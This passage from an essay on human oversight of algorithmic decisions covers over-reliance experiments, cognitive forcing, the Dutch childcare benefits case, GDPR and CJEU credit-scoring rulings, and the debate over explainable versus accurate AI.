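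A system could also report when it finds no reason for doubt. In the example, 10 percent of all recommendations are wrong, compared with 6.4 percent of those without an alert under the strict setting. A message such as "no problems found" should therefore reassure people only slightly, but it may well reassure them more than it should.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Another option, called *cognitive forcing*, is to make people think about a case before they can accept the model's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in their 2021 paper *To Trust or to Think*. People had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked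 best. People who enjoy thinking hard also benefited more than others.

Later results are mixed. De Jong and colleagues reduced over-reliance by showing only part of an explanation. But in Buçinca and colleagues' later experiment with exercise recommendations, people who chose before seeing the advice followed as much wrong advice as those who didn't.

People who answer before seeing an algorithm's output may also hold on to a wrong answer. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They then saw the output of an AI that was 86 percent accurate, and they could change their answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 53.9 percent with the AI and 55.5 percent without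 it.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If the advice people saw had been right 86 percent of the time, even switching to it at random in 28 percent of disagreements would have raised their accuracy by more than eight percentage points. Perhaps the reviews in the experiment included an unusually large share of the AI's mistakes. If so, people had more reason to keep their own answers than the 86 percent figure suggests.

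Making a judgment before seeing the algorithm's advice makes most sense for someone with evidence of her own, such as a doctor who has examined the patient. Someone without such evidence can only guess, and may then defend the guess. Judging first also creates a record of what the doctor thought before the advice influenced her, which her hospital can use to test whether her judgment adds any information to the model's prediction.

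The Dutch reviewers judged claims without seeing the risk score, which was arguably better than showing it. But because a claim had been selected for review, they could infer that it was probably among the riskiest. Mixing in randomly chosen claims, without telling reviewers which were random, would weaken that inference. It would also show how often reviewers find "errors" in ordinary claims.

### Evidence from the person affected

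A parent usually knows more about her claim than the official reviewing it. She knows where she lives, has the contract with the childcare center, and can ask the center to confirm the hours. She can therefore correct false inputs and supply overruling evidence, and she has more reason than a busy official to look for mistakes.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* gives some idea of how often such evidence succeeds. In a sample of 600 childcare claims that the model had selected, 67 parents objected or asked for a review, and 46 of them won. Parents who object probably have better cases than those who don't, and the sample was not representative of all selected claims, so we can't conclude that two thirds of all the cuts were wrong. The model selected nearly 93,000 claims for the two benefits, which led to only 3,700 formal objections.

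Officials still have to check what claimants send them, because dishonest claimants also want to win. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account of contesting decisions works best when both sides want the right answer. They leave open who should provide and assess the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict.

European law gives people some of the access they need. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can obtain the data that an organization holds about her. If the organization makes fully automated decisions about her, she can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When Article 22 allows such a decision because a contract requires it or she has consented, she can demand human intervention,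 give her point of view and contest it.

The EU's Court of Justice has clarified both articles in cases about credit scores. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that a credit agency makes an automated decision by producing a score if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Companies therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having one calculate the score and another act on it.

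In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had actually used her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far the result would have changed with different data might be. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

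Those rulings are settled law. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR also supports a right to test the model with other inputs and to learn whether equally good models disagree about the case. They rely partly on Recital 71, which calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and minimize errors. A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duty on its own. Their argument is reasonable, since a right to contest a decision is of little use without evidence, but no ruling has yet recognized such a right. They acknowledge that providing this access could be expensive and reveal trade secrets, but answer that an organization that can't support a challenge perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

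It is also unclear how much Article 22 would have helped the Dutch parents. A person decided each reviewed claim, so the final decision was not fully automated. A parent could argue that selecting her claim for review was itself an automated decision, because it delayed her money before anyone had looked at the claim.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including those that assess credit or eligibility for public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this requirement from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it for these systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The requirement lets an overseer who makes the final decision reject a system's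 recommendation, but it does not necessarily give them any evidence that the recommendation is wrong.

### Accurate systems and poor decisions

Buijsman doubts that adding a human overseer to an accurate system will reliably produce good decisions. He is replying to philosophers such as Alex London and Maya Krishnan, who hold that a sufficiently reliable system doesn't need to be explainable, and to Durán and Jongsma, whose computational reliabilism includes the same claim. His main argument accepts their premise that results matter most, but adds that results depend on what people do with the system, which its accuracy alone doesn't determine.

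In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85 percent accurate AI did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one. They also spent less time on the task, which suggests that the better AI made them careless.

Opacity also makes mistakes harder to correct. A rejected applicant can't dispute reasoning that nobody can state, and developers may struggle to fix a fault they don't understand. Buijsman adds that people have an interest in understanding and influencing decisions about their lives, even when doing so doesn't improve the results.

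Buijsman argues convincingly against judging a system by its accuracy alone, but his case for explanations is weaker. He accepts that common types of explanation have done little to improve people's decisions. He thinks this is because they don't give people a real understanding of the model, and that better explanations would help. His most direct evidence, though, comes from a few experiments, including the one with mazes, where the explanations made answers easier to check. They could do that without making the model easier to understand.

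His practical proposal doesn't depend on better explanations. Like the supporters of evaluative AI, he wants to avoid systems that hand people an answer to approve. He gives three examples of other roles for opaque AI:

- A system for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results.
- In a Swedish breast cancer screening study, a radiologist and an AI examined each patient's images independently, and a warning from either could lead to further tests.
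- A health insurer's system pays straightforward claims automatically, and employees assess the rest without AI advice.

In each case, a person can explain the final diagnosis or rejection without referring to the AI's output.

The insurance example is uncomfortably similar to the Dutch system, which approved low-risk claims automatically and sent the riskiest to staff who saw neither a score nor a reason. Those staff could also have explained a cut by citing a legal requirement. The important difference may be how employees understand the cases they receive. The insurer presents them as complicated claims that need human attention, and employees pay many of them. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp report that Dutch officials often took a very critical view of people labeled as possible fraudsters and penalized small errors. Leaving the final decision to people does little good if they treat the AI's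 selection of a case as a sign of wrongdoing.

Defenders of opaque systems have a good reply to Buijsman. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes their view that doctors should judge a model by the same standards as drugs and other treatments. A trial could compare patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors don't, so the results would include any harm from over-reliance or under-reliance. If patients did better with the model, its opacity would be no reason to withhold it. If doctors worsened the results by overriding the model badly, giving them less influence over the decision might help more than giving them explanations. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, the argument from results gives no reason to reject it.

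Grote questions the comparison with drugs, because a model's performance may not carry over to a hospital with different cameras or patients. In one study, many models that seemed to detect Covid-19 accurately from chest X-rays relied on clues such as text on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote says transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a model work in new places, though it can help auditors find such shortcuts. A hospital that adopts an opaque model based on a trial elsewhere would therefore still need to measure its own results, including how often its doctors override the model and how often those overrides are right.
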